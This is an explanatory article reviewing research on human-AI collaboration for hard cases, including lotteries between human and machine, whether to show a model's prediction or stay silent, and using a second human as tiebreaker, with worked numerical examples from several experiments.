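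Jain and colleagues also draw on the philosopher John Broome's account of fairness. Broome holds that people can have a claim to a good even when there isn't enough for everyone, and that giving it to whoever has the slightly stronger claim overrides the other claims. A lottery weighted by the strength of claims gives each person a chance, which partly satisfies their claim. Machine predictions strengthen the argument, because a small difference in predicted merit may just be error.

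The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that a weighted lottery can give a medicine to someone who would otherwise lose a finger while another patient dies for lack of it. Jain and colleagues accept that very strong and very weak claims should stay out of the lottery. In one of their schemes, half the places go to the strongest candidates, and a weighted lottery among the next strongest fills the rest. When they simulated this scheme with a quarter of candidates selected, the share of selected candidates who proved suitable fell by about two percentage points. With more than two decision-makers, the share of people rejected by all of them fell by more than 20%.

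They found a similarly small loss of accuracy in Swiss records of 78,294 unemployed people, where the task was to identify those likely to stay out of work for at least a year. Choosing the quarter with the highest predicted risk was right about 63% of the time, and filling half the places by lottery near the cut-off lowered this by 0.8 percentage points. A more selective lottery lowered accuracy less. They trained 11 versions of a model on different samples of the data, gave places to people whom every version ranked in the top quarter, and held a lottery among those on whom the versions disagreed. With one type of model, this filled about a third of the places by lottery and lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points.

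Jain and colleagues cite other researchers' proposals to remove such disagreement between models, either by retraining the models until their predictions agree or by making no prediction about the people affected. Human judges also disagree with one another and with their own earlier rulings, but Jain and colleagues argue that this inconsistency isn't random enough to spread errors fairly, because social biases concentrate bad outcomes on marginalised groups. If so, the human's errors in the example of the 100 people would not be independent, and both the coin and the human alone would spare fewer people than the table shows.

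The argument from claims doesn't apply to every hard case. Jain and colleagues exclude criminal justice, because a defendant isn't competing with other defendants and is owed a judgement on the evidence. Similarly, a patient waiting for a diagnosis has a claim to the most accurate answer available. A lottery between the human and the machine is compatible with that claim when the two are tied, but if one is known to be better, a patient assigned to the other can reasonably object, even if the lottery spreads errors more evenly over everyone else.

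## Should the human see the machine's answer on a hard case?

When a hard case goes to a person, by lottery or any other rule, the designer still has to decide whether to show that person the machine's answer. The machine has usually produced one already, so showing it takes almost no effort. But people sometimes adopt an answer they are shown, and the machine's answer to a hard case is often wrong.

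### Four messages about the same pictures

Bondi and colleagues tested this in their Serengeti experiment. Each participant judged 20 pictures in each of four conditions: no message, a notice that the model had deferred, the model's prediction ("animal" or "no animal"), or both. The researchers matched pictures to conditions at random, in four arrangements, so that no condition would get the easier pictures. They did not tell participants that the model had deferred all 80 pictures.

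They also chose the pictures so that the model was right on exactly half of those with animals and half of the empty ones. Among all the pictures it deferred, the model was right on 57.7%.

| Message | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| Deferral notice only | 61.9% |
| Prediction only | about 56.5% |
| Notice and prediction | about 59% |

The last two figures follow from averages the researchers published for pairs of conditions. The notice alone raised accuracy by 3.5 points, which would mean about 45 more correct answers over the 1,297 deferred pictures in the test set. Showing the prediction lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%, averaged over pictures with and without the notice. Accuracy fell most when the model was wrong and participants saw only its prediction. They were right on 41.9% of those pictures, worse than guessing, compared with about half in the other conditions.

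Bondi and colleagues suspect that the notice made people concentrate harder, and suggest recording response times in later studies to check. If so, the gain may not carry over to a working system. Only half the pictures in the experiment came with the notice, so participants could save their effort for those. A reviewer who receives only deferred pictures has no easier ones to save effort on.

### Why wrong answers did more harm than right ones did good

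Seeing the model's prediction alone raised participants' accuracy by 5.1 points on pictures the model got right and lowered it by 8.7 points on pictures the model got wrong.

Bondi and colleagues explain this by how often people already agreed with the model. Without its prediction, participants were right on 66.3% of the pictures that the model got right, so a correct prediction could improve only the other 33.7% of answers. They were right on 50.5% of the pictures that the model got wrong, so a wrong prediction could spoil a larger share of answers.

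Seeing the model's prediction raised people's agreement with it by 11.6 points when they had low confidence in their own judgement, and by 4.5 points when they had high confidence. Since more people are unsure on hard cases, showing the prediction probably has a larger effect on decisions on those cases, whether good or bad.

The asymmetry doesn't depend on people and the model erring on the same pictures, although they tended to do so and the researchers connect the two. If the errors had been independent, participants would have been right on 58.4% of pictures whether the model was right or wrong. A correct prediction could then have improved 41.6% of answers, and a wrong one could have spoiled 58.4%. The difference would still be 16.8 points.

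Participants were not much more likely to be swayed by wrong predictions than by correct ones. A gain of 5.1 points out of a possible 33.7 means that about 15% of those who would have contradicted a correct prediction went along with it. For wrong predictions, the gain was 8.7 points out of a possible 50.5, or about 17%.

Suppose a shown answer persuades the same share k of dissenters whether it is right or wrong. In the invented table of 100 hard cases, only the machine was right on 25 and only the human on 20. If k is one fifth, showing the machine's answer corrects five human errors and spoils four correct answers, so the human's accuracy rises from 50% to 51%. In general,

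change in human accuracy = k × (machine accuracy − human accuracy)

Showing the person the machine's answer has the same expected effect as a lottery that gives the machine each case with probability k. Whether it helps or hurts depends on whether the machine is better than the person on those cases. In the Serengeti sample the machine was 8.4 points worse, so with k at one sixth, the expected loss was 1.4 points. The actual loss was about 1.8 points, because people were slightly more likely to follow the machine's wrong predictions than its correct ones.

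So the result depends a good deal on how the researchers chose the pictures. If the model had been right on 57.7% of them, as it was across all the pictures it deferred, and the gain of 5.1 points and loss of 8.7 had stayed the same, showing its prediction would have lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points. Above about 63%, showing it would have helped. Predictions that are right exactly half the time are uninformative, and people who knew this would ignore them. But the participants had reason to think better of the model, because it had been right on nine of the ten practice examples.

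Bondi and colleagues think this pattern, in which the notice helps and the prediction hurts, is unlikely to hold for other datasets, other uses of AI or people with more expertise. Two specialists who work with the Serengeti pictures took the same survey. Both did better with the notice, but the four messages affected them somewhat differently than they affected the online participants.

### An experiment that favours showing it

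For fact-checking, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) instead recommends that the AI decide the cases on which it is confident and that people get the rest, together with the AI's assessment.

Their participants classified statements drawn from Wikipedia as true or false. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o, among the best models available when they ran the experiment in 2024. It had no internet access, but participants could search the web. Participants saw a probability, such as 0.7, that the statement was true. The researchers had adjusted these probabilities so that about 70% of the statements marked 0.7 were true. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct classification, plus a chance of a further prize that grew with their accuracy.

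There are too many ways of showing or hiding the AI's assessment to test them all, so the researchers estimated a single curve, V(x), which is the share of statements that people classify correctly when the AI's stated probability is x. If the AI decides instead, its accuracy is x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. In the first stage, 1,501 people classified 30 statements each with the AI's assessment in view. When the assessment was 0.5, people were right 62% of the time and the AI 50%. At 0.81, people were right 79% of the time and the AI 81%. The AI did better whenever its assessment was below 0.33 or above 0.69, so the best policy is to automate those statements and leave the rest to people.

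The shape of the curve also determines whether people should see the assessment. Suppose half the statements have an assessment of 0.24 and half 0.81. People who see these numbers are right on 73% and 79% of the statements respectively, an average of 76%. People who know only the overall average, about 0.52, would be right on roughly 63%. Seeing the assessment helps here because the curve bends upwards. The curve is much flatter in the middle, so seeing the assessment makes little difference there. For statements at 0.50 and 0.65, people who see the numbers are right on about 64.5% on average, and people who know only the average are right on about 64%.

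In the second stage, the researchers tried five policies on 2,000 new participants, each of whom classified eight statements under every policy.

| Who decides | What people see | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI if confident, otherwise people | AI's probability | 74.9% |
| AI if confident, otherwise people | No assessment for the individual statement | 74.7% |
| Always people | AI's probability | 72.3% |
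| Always people | One of three probability levels | 72.5% |
| Always people | No assessment for the individual statement | 68.9% |

The AI alone would have been right on 73.3%, so dividing the statements between people and the AI improved on the AI alone. Showing people the AI's assessment on the uncertain statements added only 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant. Even if the whole difference came from the roughly 45% of statements that went to people, it would be less than half a point on those statements. An assessment near 0.5 gives people very little to act on. Agarwal and colleagues also mention that assigning some statements at random, instead of dividing them at a threshold, would gain a negligible amount.

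The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the average probability that a message conveys, which isn't quite true. People who saw no assessments did up to two points better than the curve predicted, probably because the statements the AI was confident about were also somewhat easier for people.

### Why people gained so little from good advice

When the AI was confident, people who saw its assessment would have done better to copy it. At least 7.7% of their errors came from combining the AI's assessment badly with their own evidence. The main problem was overconfidence in their own evidence. People were wrong about 29% of the statements they rated as certainly false and 16% of those they rated as certainly true. The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting people's neglect of the AI would raise it by only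 0.1.

A designer might try to compensate by exaggerating the AI's assessments, for example by reporting 0.75 as certainty. The researchers predict 73.5% accuracy with honest reports. Exaggeration would raise this to 74.7% if people kept taking the reports at face value, but lower it to 73.3% once they learned to discount them.

When people saw the AI's assessment, they also searched less and spent less time on each statement (44.6 seconds, compared with 48.3 without it). Most of the drop came on statements where the AI was confident. People spent about 40% less time when its assessment was 1 than when it was 0.5. For assessments between 0.25 and 0.75, seeing the assessment reduced the time by only about one second per statement, and the researchers found no loss in the quality of people's own evidence. Showing people an answer is therefore less likely to stop them from thinking on hard cases,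 provided they can see that the AI is uncertain.

The paper also estimates the effect of using a newer model. GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model, correctly classified 86.4% of a sample of the statements with web search. With this model, the best policy would still send 13.9% of statements to people, but the gain over letting the AI decide everything would fall from 2.3 points to 0.4.

Even 0.4 may be too high, because it assumes that people would do as well on the statements Sol is uncertain about as on those GPT-4o was uncertain about. A statement that Sol is still uncertain about after a web search is probably harder for a person with a search engine than one that GPT-4o had to judge without searching. Some may have no answer that a person could find. When the researchers checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors, they attributed 12 to wrong or ambiguous entries in the answer key.

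### Radiologists and trivia players

Professionals don't necessarily use the machine's answer any better. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) varied whether radiologists received AI predictions and whether they received contextual information about the case. The contextual information improved their performance, but on average the predictions did not. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own evidence, so a misleading shadow on a scan could count twice, once in their own reading and once in the AI's. The researchers conclude that unless radiologists can overcome these errors, a case should usually go to the radiologist alone or the AI alone.

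The fact-checking paper compares how radiologists and fact-checkers combined the AI's assessment with their own evidence. In its simplest model, a person raises the odds implied by the AI's assessment to one power, raises the odds implied by their own evidence to another, and multiplies the results. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, both powers should be 1. For radiologists, the powers were about 0.26 for the AI's assessment and 0.87 for their own evidence. For fact-checkers, they were about 0.8 and 1.6.

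Suppose the AI puts the chance of "yes" at 80%, the person's own evidence puts it at 30%, and "yes" and "no" were equally likely beforehand. The correct odds of "yes" are 4 × 3/7, about 1.7 to 1, or a 63% chance. With the radiologists' powers the chance is about 41%, and with the fact-checkers' about 44%. Both groups would answer "no", the radiologists because they discount the AI and the fact-checkers because they overrate their own evidence.

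Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, re-analysed the radiologists' data alongside their own experiment on AI recommendations. In both, people gave the AI too little weight, even though it was often more accurate than they were.

Results from the trivia tournaments run by Gor and colleagues seem to support showing the answer much more strongly. On questions where teams could discuss the AI agents' answers, the players' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, an agent picked at random from the team's two was right 59.4% of the time, and the team's final answer after discussion was right 81.7% of the time. The players kept 98.0% of their correct answers and adopted a correct AI answer in 94.4% of the cases where they needed one.

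Teams were less successful when the agents disagreed. If one agent repeated the team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, the team failed to choose the right one 64.5% of the time. An agent that shares the human's mistake can therefore do harm by seeming to confirm it. The confidence scores were little help, since decisions based on them were right only 52.3% of the time.

In the same tournaments, teams delegated some questions to an agent without seeing its answer. The agent could answer as soon as it was ready, and a wrong answer lost the team points and shut it out of the question. Players could prevent this by muting the agent for the rest of the game. Gor and colleagues estimate that muting helped eight of the nine teams, which captured 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight. But only 9% of muting decisions came at the best moment, and 73% came too late, after the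 agent had had the chance to lose points.

These results don't settle whether it is better to delegate without seeing the agent's answer or to look at it first, because the two decisions arose on different kinds of question and nobody assigned teams to one or the other. They do show that a designer can separate advising from deciding, since a muted agent could no longer decide for the team but players still saw its suggestions on the discussion questions.

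### What separates these results

The machine's accuracy relative to the person's accounts for most of the pattern.

| Cases | Machine alone | People without its answer | People with its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serengeti, no deferral notice | 50% | 58.4% | about 56.5% |
| Serengeti, with deferral notice | 50% | 61.9% | about 59% |
| Fact-checking, people decide every statement | 73.3% | 68.9% | 72.3% |
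| Trivia discussion questions | 59.4% | 42.8% | 81.7% |

In every row, people's accuracy moved toward the machine's when they saw its answer, falling where the machine was worse and rising where it was better. The two-answer display that Xu and colleagues tried fits this pattern, since it brought individuals up to about the level of a more accurate model.

The uncertain statements in the fact-checking experiment fit this pattern less well. Sending 45.5% of statements to people produced an estimated gain of 2.3 points, which implies that people were about five points more accurate than the AI on those statements. If they had followed a bare "true" or "false" as often as the Serengeti participants followed "animal" or "no animal", their accuracy on those statements should have dropped by about one point, but there was no measurable drop.

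They may have escaped because they saw a probability. Suppose a volunteer leans 60% towards "empty" and the machine answers "animal". If she believes the machine is right nine times in ten, as in the Serengeti practice examples, the odds for "animal" are 9 × 2/3, or 6 to 1, and she should switch. If she sees instead that the machine gives "animal" only a 55% chance, the odds are about 0.8 to 1, and she should keep her answer. A label without a probability hides the machine's low confidence, which is the most important fact on a hard case.

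The evidence for this is suggestive. On Serengeti pictures that the model got wrong, participants did worse than chance when they saw only its prediction, but not when they also saw that it had deferred. In the fact-checking experiment, three levels of probability worked as well as exact ones, so people seem to need a warning that the model is unsure more than they need an exact probability. But neither experiment compared a label with a probability on the same cases, and the expected loss of one point is so small that its absence proves little. Probabilities don't guarantee a benefit either, because the radiologists had them and did not gain on average.

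Overlapping errors explain less than one might expect. By the arithmetic above, they don't change the average effect of showing an answer as long as right and wrong answers are equally persuasive. The measured overlap also doesn't look very different between the fact-checking and Serengeti data. Among fact-checkers without help, the correlation between human and AI assessments was 0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones. For the Serengeti pictures it was 0.27, but that figure comes from comparing the model's scores with averages over many people, which tends to raise a correlation. Overlap matters more because it limits how much anyone can gain from seeing the answer.

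Expertise doesn't predict who gained. Experienced trivia players gained a great deal, untrained fact-checkers gained something, and professional radiologists gained nothing on average.

A more promising difference is whether people can check the answer they are shown. A trivia player who couldn't recall a name may recognise it on seeing it, and can test it against the clues in the question. Gor and colleagues found that players abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an agent's explanation cited specific clues, although the study didn't vary the explanations experimentally. Someone looking at a distant herd can check "no animal" only against the same few pixels. Being able to check answers would explain how the trivia teams could do far better than either the players or a typical agent alone, which is impossible if people follow right and wrong answers equally often.

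When a designer can show only a bare label and people can't check the case, the safest course is to find out whether people or the machine are more accurate on such cases before showing anything. Testing the display itself would take about 11,800 judgements with the answer and as many without for an 80% chance of detecting a loss as small as the 1.8 points in the Serengeti experiment, or fewer if the same people and pictures appear in both groups. Detecting that the machine is 8.4 points less accurate than people takes only about 550 cases for each. That comparison gives a good indication of whether showing the answer will help or hurt, but not of how much. A system that learns which answers to show would need such measurements for every kind of case it treats differently.

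## What do people infer when the machine stays silent?

When a system shows its answers on only some cases, people may take a missing answer as a sign that the case is difficult, that the machine found nothing, or that the machine is careful and its other answers deserve more trust. Which conclusion is right depends on the rule for withholding answers.

Suppose 30 of 100 patients have pneumonia. One machine flags patients only when it finds signs of the disease, and it flags 24 of the 30 sick patients and 7 of the 70 healthy ones. Only 6 of the 69 patients it doesn't flag are sick, so its silence lowers the chance of pneumonia from 30% to about 9%. A second machine answers "yes" or "no" for every patient except the 20 for whom its confidence is low, 10 of whom are sick. Its silence raises the chance to 50%. A doctor who mistakes the second machine for the first will take its silence as a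 sign of health and send sick people home.

Silence can also be a reason to trust the answers a machine does give. If the second machine would be right on 80 of 100 patients, but on only 10 of the 20 it is unsure about, then staying silent on those 20 leaves it right on 70 of the 80 it answers, or 87.5%.

### Clinicians who saw only some of the predictions

*Selective prediction* means hiding a model's predictions where they might mislead people. Researchers who simulate it usually assume that people who don't see a prediction decide as they would have without any AI. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states.

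Each clinician judged nine cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure, which can come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or any combination of them. Each case therefore required separate decisions about whether to give antibiotics, diuretics and steroids. Clinicians judged the first three cases without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see the AI's score for all three diseases. The other 134 used a version that hid some scores and displayed "the model defers to you" instead. Before starting, this group had to confirm that a hidden score did not mean the AI had ruled the disease in or out.

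The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which scores to hide. They hid 28 of the 135 predictions, and the AI was right on only about 10% of those. No working system could choose so well, but the design separates people's reaction to a hidden score from how well the hidden scores were chosen. Without AI, clinicians were right on 62% of the same decisions, so many were hard for them too.

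| Decisions where the AI was mostly wrong | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated, among patients who didn't need it | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Not treated, among patients who needed it | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the bad predictions prevented the increase in needless treatment. But clinicians whose bad predictions were hidden missed as many necessary treatments as those who saw them, and 11 more per hundred than clinicians without AI. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may be the more harmful error in this condition. The rise in missed treatments was statistically significant, while the drop in accuracy from 62% to 55% was not. The researchers compared each AI condition only with decisions made without AI, so the recovery from 50% to 55% is less certain than it looks.

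They suggest that clinicians may have taken a hidden score to mean that the disease was absent, despite the earlier check, or may have thought more readily of the diseases with visible scores. Both explanations imply that clinicians became less willing to treat the hidden disease in general, so needless treatments should have fallen below 40% as well. The estimate shows no such fall, but it is too imprecise to rule out a moderate one.

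Tiredness is another possible explanation, because the cases without AI always came first. Comparing the two randomly assigned groups avoids this problem. In that comparison, hiding the scores reduced needless treatments by 14 points and left missed treatments about the same.

There is weak evidence that clinicians also took silence as a sign of difficulty. On a four-point scale, they rated cases 1.27 on average when the system hid scores and 1.17 when there was no AI. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among the 181 clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among the 78 who had. The researchers did not test this difference, and the experienced group contained more physicians, so experience may not be the cause.

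The deferral notice in the Serengeti experiment raised accuracy, but that system withheld its only answer. These clinicians could still see scores for other diseases beside the missing one, so they had more from which to infer what the gap meant.

### How silence on one case affects the next

Silence may also change how people respond when the machine next gives advice. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested this with 455 participants who each made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Each decision had four or five options, two of which were good. Participants picked an option, saw a message from an AI adviser and could then change their choice. They never learned whether they had chosen well.

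The researchers randomly assigned participants to an adviser that always made a recommendation or to one that sometimes displayed "No advice available". They described the second adviser as giving advice when it is likely to help, but it actually withheld advice on two randomly chosen decisions between the third and the sixth. On the last two decisions, both advisers recommended a good option that the participant had not chosen, and the researchers counted how often participants switched to it.

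| Participants | Adviser always spoke | Adviser was sometimes silent |
|---|---|---|
| 115 who rated their financial skills highest | 38.2% switched | 53.3% switched |
| The other 340 | 73.4% switched | 68.1% switched |

The difference between the two groups' reactions was statistically significant, although the fall among the other 340 was not significant by itself. Because that group is about three times as large, the two changes almost cancel out, and a trial that reported only the average would have found that silence made no difference.

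Among the self-rated experts, silence seems to have prevented a decline in how often they took the machine's advice when their first choice was poor. Those whose adviser always gave advice took it 56.7% of the time early on and 41.4% later. For those whose adviser was sometimes silent, the rate rose from 60.6% to 67.2%.

Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to mental effort, since confident people must keep weighing the advice against their own opinion. On a five-point scale, self-rated experts rated their effort at 2.1 with the sometimes silent adviser and 2.6 with the other adviser, while everyone else reported 2.8 with both. But the researchers estimate that reduced effort accounts for only 2.3 points of the total increase in switching of about 15 points. They found almost no other effect of silence, but their model assumed that any such effect was the same for both groups, so a gain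 in one could cancel a loss in the other.

The self-rated experts did not become measurably more confident in the AI's recommendations, so the experiment gives no evidence that they took silence as a sign that the AI was careful. That inference would have been wrong here, because the silences were random and the advice was equally good in both conditions.

The advisers also differed in how often they disagreed with participants. On the two decisions where one adviser was silent, the other recommended the good option that the participant hadn't picked. The researchers found no link between disagreement and later switching among self-rated experts, but that check covered only about half of the 115.

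The advice in this experiment always pointed to a good option, which matters on hard cases. A machine that is often wrong can make people worse off by keeping their attention, unless they are wrong even more often than the machine.

### Learning when to show the answer

In both experiments, the researchers decided in advance when the machine would be silent. A working system needs a rule for when to stay silent. *Should I Stay or Should I Show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) derives the best rule for a system that can show its answer on only a limited share of cases, for instance because each answer costs money to produce.

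Let r₀(x) be the chance that a person errs on a case with features x without seeing the answer, and r₁(x) the chance that they err after seeing it. The *value of information* is the expected fall in error from showing it:

VoI(x) = r₀(x) − r₁(x)

Write d(x) = 1 if the system shows its answer and d(x) = 0 if it doesn't. People's overall error rate is then

average of r₀(x) − average of d(x) × VoI(x)

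The first part is the error rate if the system never shows anything. The policy can't change it, so the best policy makes the second part as large as possible. It ranks cases by VoI and shows answers from the top down until it uses up the budget or VoI reaches zero. If the budget is a share B of cases, the threshold is the larger of zero and the VoI that exactly a share B of cases exceed.

The following invented example has 100 cases of four kinds.

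| Kind | Cases | Error without answer | Error with answer | VoI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| B | 20 | 45% | 25% | 20 points |
| C | 30 | 30% | 20% | 10 points |
| D | 30 | 10% | 20% | −10 points |

People make 31 errors if the system never shows its answer and 27 if it always does. With a budget of 20 cases, the rule shows the answers for kind B, which also brings the total down to 27. With a budget of 50, it adds kind C and the total falls to 24. With a budget of 90, it still shows only those 50 answers, because showing the rest would not reduce errors.

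A designer who used the budget of 20 on the cases people find hardest would pick kind A and gain nothing. The same is often true of other hard cases. When the person and the machine are equally accurate, VoI is about zero as long as people follow the machine's right and wrong answers equally often. The rule therefore keeps the machine silent in these cases whenever the budget would help more elsewhere.

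### What the estimate needs

A person cannot decide the same case for the first time both with and without the machine's answer, so Giacchetta and colleagues use cases with known correct answers that different people judged in each condition. The two groups must come from the same population, and every kind of case must appear in both conditions.

They then estimate errors separately for each possible correct answer. Suppose an email has a 70% chance of being fraudulent. Without help, people miss 30% of frauds like this one and wrongly reject 10% of similar legitimate emails. That makes r₀ 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 24%. With the machine's answer, both error rates are 20%, so r₁ is 20% and VoI is 4 percentage points.

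Errors in these estimates can make the policy worse than permanent silence. The researchers prove that the extra error is at most

√b × e − t × b

where b is the share of answers shown, e is the typical (root-mean-square) error in the VoI estimates, and t is the threshold. If a system shows a quarter of its answers, its estimates are typically off by 10 points and its threshold is 5 points, the formula allows up to 3.75 points of harm.

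Tests of the policy used recorded human decisions about 1,000 emails and 1,200 distorted photographs. For emails, people were right about 79% of the time without the machine's answer and 76% with it. The learned policy reached about 81% with a budget of 30%, but fell slightly below 79% at budgets of 70% or more, where it showed some harmful answers. A policy that showed answers on the cases where a model was most uncertain never did better than showing no answers. For photographs, showing every answer raised accuracy from about 77% to 85%, and the learned policy added at most one more percentage point.

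The method assumes that a person's decision depends only on what the system shows on that case. It also estimates r₀ from people who worked without any AI, although users of the finished system will know that it is withholding help. The clinical study suggests that these situations may differ, and the finance study suggests that silence on one case can affect decisions on later ones. A designer could get a better estimate by measuring r₀ among people who use a selective system and see its actual message, though a new policy might still change how people respond.

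The wording of the message may matter too. Participants in the user studies read that "assistance is not required" when the policy withheld its answer. On kind A, where people are wrong half the time, that message would badly mislead them, because they need help that the machine can't give.

### Two user studies

Giacchetta and colleagues compared their policy with people's own choices in two studies. In the first, 272 participants classified emails, and in the second, 273 classified photographs. Each participant judged 20 items. Some could request the machine's answer on up to 6 or 14 items, while for others the policy chose when to show it, within the same limits. For photographs, the answer was a list of likely categories, often with only one entry.

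| | People chose when to see it | Policy chose |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs: accuracy | 77% | 80% |
| Emails: accuracy | 83% | 82% |
| Photographs: followed the answer | 93% | 91% |
| Emails: followed the answer | 96% | 85% |

The policy had a statistically significant advantage on photographs but no apparent advantage on emails. The researchers suggest that people are less inclined to follow advice they didn't ask for. If the machine's answer had automatically become the decision whenever the policy showed it, accuracy on emails would have been 85%. That is significantly higher than the 82% participants achieved under the policy, but not significantly higher than the 83% achieved by people who chose for themselves.

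The difference in how often people follow advice may have a simpler explanation. People who ask for help are probably unsure and ready to accept it, while the policy also gives answers to people who have already made up their minds.

Even on photographs, people may have done better under the policy because it gave them more help, not because it picked better cases. The policy supplied the answer 14 times, while people who could request it up to 14 times did so six times on average. The researchers had also told these people that, if scores tied for a bonus, those who had asked for less help would win. Neither study included a group that saw answers on randomly chosen items, which would have helped separate the two explanations.

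### When people interpret the choice to speak

The best policy also depends on whether people consider how the machine decides when to speak. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, study an algorithm that has many facts about a case but can show a person only a few of them. In their model, a *sophisticated* person considers both the facts shown and why the algorithm picked them, while a *naive* person considers only the facts shown.

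The same distinction applies to silence. Suppose 40 of 100 patients are ill, and a machine classifies all 100 correctly but can report on only 40 of them. Missing an illness is twice as bad as treating a healthy person, so a doctor with no other information treats everyone.

| The machine reports | Needless treatments, sophisticated doctor | Needless treatments, naive doctor |
|---|---|---|
| "Ill" for the 40 ill patients | 0 | 60 |
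| "Healthy" for 40 of the 60 healthy patients | 20 | 20 |

If the machine reports every ill patient, a sophisticated doctor realises that the others are healthy and does not treat them. A naive doctor learns nothing from the machine's silence and treats the unreported patients too. Reporting healthy patients instead is much better for the naive doctor but makes no use of the sophisticated doctor's ability to interpret silence.

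Guo and Spiess prove that a policy designed for sophisticated people can perform arbitrarily badly with naive ones. The best policy for sophisticated people can also be intractable to compute, while the best one for naive people is tractable if the number of facts shown is fixed. They recommend designing for naive people, since sophisticated people do at least as well as naive ones under the same policy. But sophisticated people may then do much worse than they would under the best policy for them, as in the table.

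In a simulation with data on about 1,500 homes, choosing up to ten facts to suit each home cut the loss by more than half compared with always showing the same facts. It also did better than showing all 43 available facts, because some facts mislead more than they help. The simulation calculated people's beliefs from a formula, so it doesn't show how real buyers or valuers would respond.

The clinicians in the respiratory study may have been neither naive nor sophisticated. Naive clinicians would have ignored the hidden scores and decided as they did without AI, and sophisticated ones would have remembered that a hidden score did not mean the AI had ruled the disease out. If hiding scores caused the extra missed treatments, the clinicians inferred something from it that the rule did not justify, and a policy designed for either type could fail with them.

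## Does a second human break the tie better than chance?

A designer can have a second human break ties, rather than leave the decision to one person who may or may not see the machine's answer. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied one version of this in *The hybrid confirmation tree*. The first human and the machine answer independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, the second human's answer decides.

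When there are two possible answers, asking a second person to break the tie amounts to a majority vote among two people and a machine, except that the second person votes only if the first person and the machine disagree. At least one human backs every decision, which matters where the law requires human oversight.

### What the second person adds

Suppose every human is right with probability h and the machine with probability m, and their errors are independent. The tree is right if the first human and the machine are both right, or if they disagree and the second human is right:

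accuracy = hm + [h(1 − m) + (1 − h)m] × h

The part in square brackets is the chance of disagreement, which is also the share of cases that need a second person.

In a hard case with h = 0.55 and m = 0.60, the human and the machine are both right with probability 0.33 and disagree with probability 0.22 + 0.27 = 0.49. The tree's accuracy is 0.33 + 0.49 × 0.55, or about 60.0%. A coin toss between the human and the machine would average 57.5%, and the machine alone would score 60%. So the second person improves on the coin by about 2.5 points but only matches using the machine without any people.

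| Each human | Machine alone | Fair coin | Tree | Cases needing a second person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 80.0% | 89.6% | 32% |
| 60% | 60% | 60.0% | 64.8% | 48% |
| 55% | 60% | 57.5% | 60.0% | 49% |
| 50% | 60% | 55.0% | 55.0% | 50% |
| 45% | 60% | 52.5% | 50.0% | 51% |

The tree beats the coin whenever h is above one half, because the second person then settles more than half of the disagreements correctly. Beating the machine is harder. The tree departs from the machine's answer only when both people oppose it. In the hard case, two people correct a wrong machine 0.55² × 0.40 = 12.10% of the time and outvote a right one 0.45² × 0.60 = 12.15% of the time. In general, the tree beats the machine when

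m/(1 − m) < [h/(1 − h)]²

If people are right 80% of the time, the tree improves on any machine that is less than 94% accurate. That limit falls to 59.9% if people are right 55% of the time, and to 54% if they are right 52% of the time. The machine must also be more than 50% accurate, or the tree does worse than one person alone. On hard cases, therefore, the tree achieves complementarity only within a narrow range of machine accuracy.

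### A weak second person, or one who makes the same mistakes

When h falls below one half, the second person breaks the tie correctly less often than a coin would, as the last row of the table shows. Berger and colleagues call it unlikely that humans and machines would both do worse than chance. That is probably true of a whole dataset, but people can do worse than chance on a particular kind of case, as they did on Koriat's misleading questions, which most people got wrong.

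A second person needs to be right more than half the time to beat a coin flip only when there are two possible answers. With more than two, the human and the AI can disagree and both be wrong, in which case choosing between their answers by coin flip always fails. If that happens in a fifth of disagreements, the coin flip settles 40% of them correctly, so a second person who gets 45% right does better.

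Two people may also make the same mistakes. Berger and colleagues measure this with Cohen's κ, which is 0 when two people agree only as often as their accuracies imply and 1 when they always agree. In their model, the second person copies the first with some probability and otherwise answers independently. For two equally accurate people, that probability equals κ. If the machine's errors remain independent, the formula simplifies to

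accuracy = h + (1 − κ) × h(1 − h)(2m − 1)

In the hard case, the tree scores 60.0% when κ is 0, 57.5% when it is 0.5, and 55% when it is 1. At 0.5 the second person breaks the tie no better than a coin flip, and at 1 they always repeat the first person's answer.

The first person and the machine can share errors too. If κ is 0.2 between them and 0.5 between the two people, the tree scores about 57.2%, slightly below the coin. It sends 39% of cases to a second person instead of 49%, partly because shared failures, which never reach the second person, rise from 18% of cases to 23%.

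### Compared with three people

Berger and colleagues tested the tree on six published datasets in which people and machines had answered the same questions. They simulated it by placing the machine's answer between the recorded answers of every pair of people. Then they compared the tree with a majority vote of three people.

| Dataset | Cases | Tree's gain over three people |
|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer, dermoscope images | 100 | 10.4 points |
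| Skin cancer, ordinary photographs | 100 | 8.5 points |
| Deepfake videos | 54 | 7.9 points |
| Criminal rearrest | 1,000 | 2.3 points |
| Geopolitical events, Hybrid Forecasting Competition | 52 | 10.4 points |
| Geopolitical events, ForecastBench | 422 | 4.5 points |

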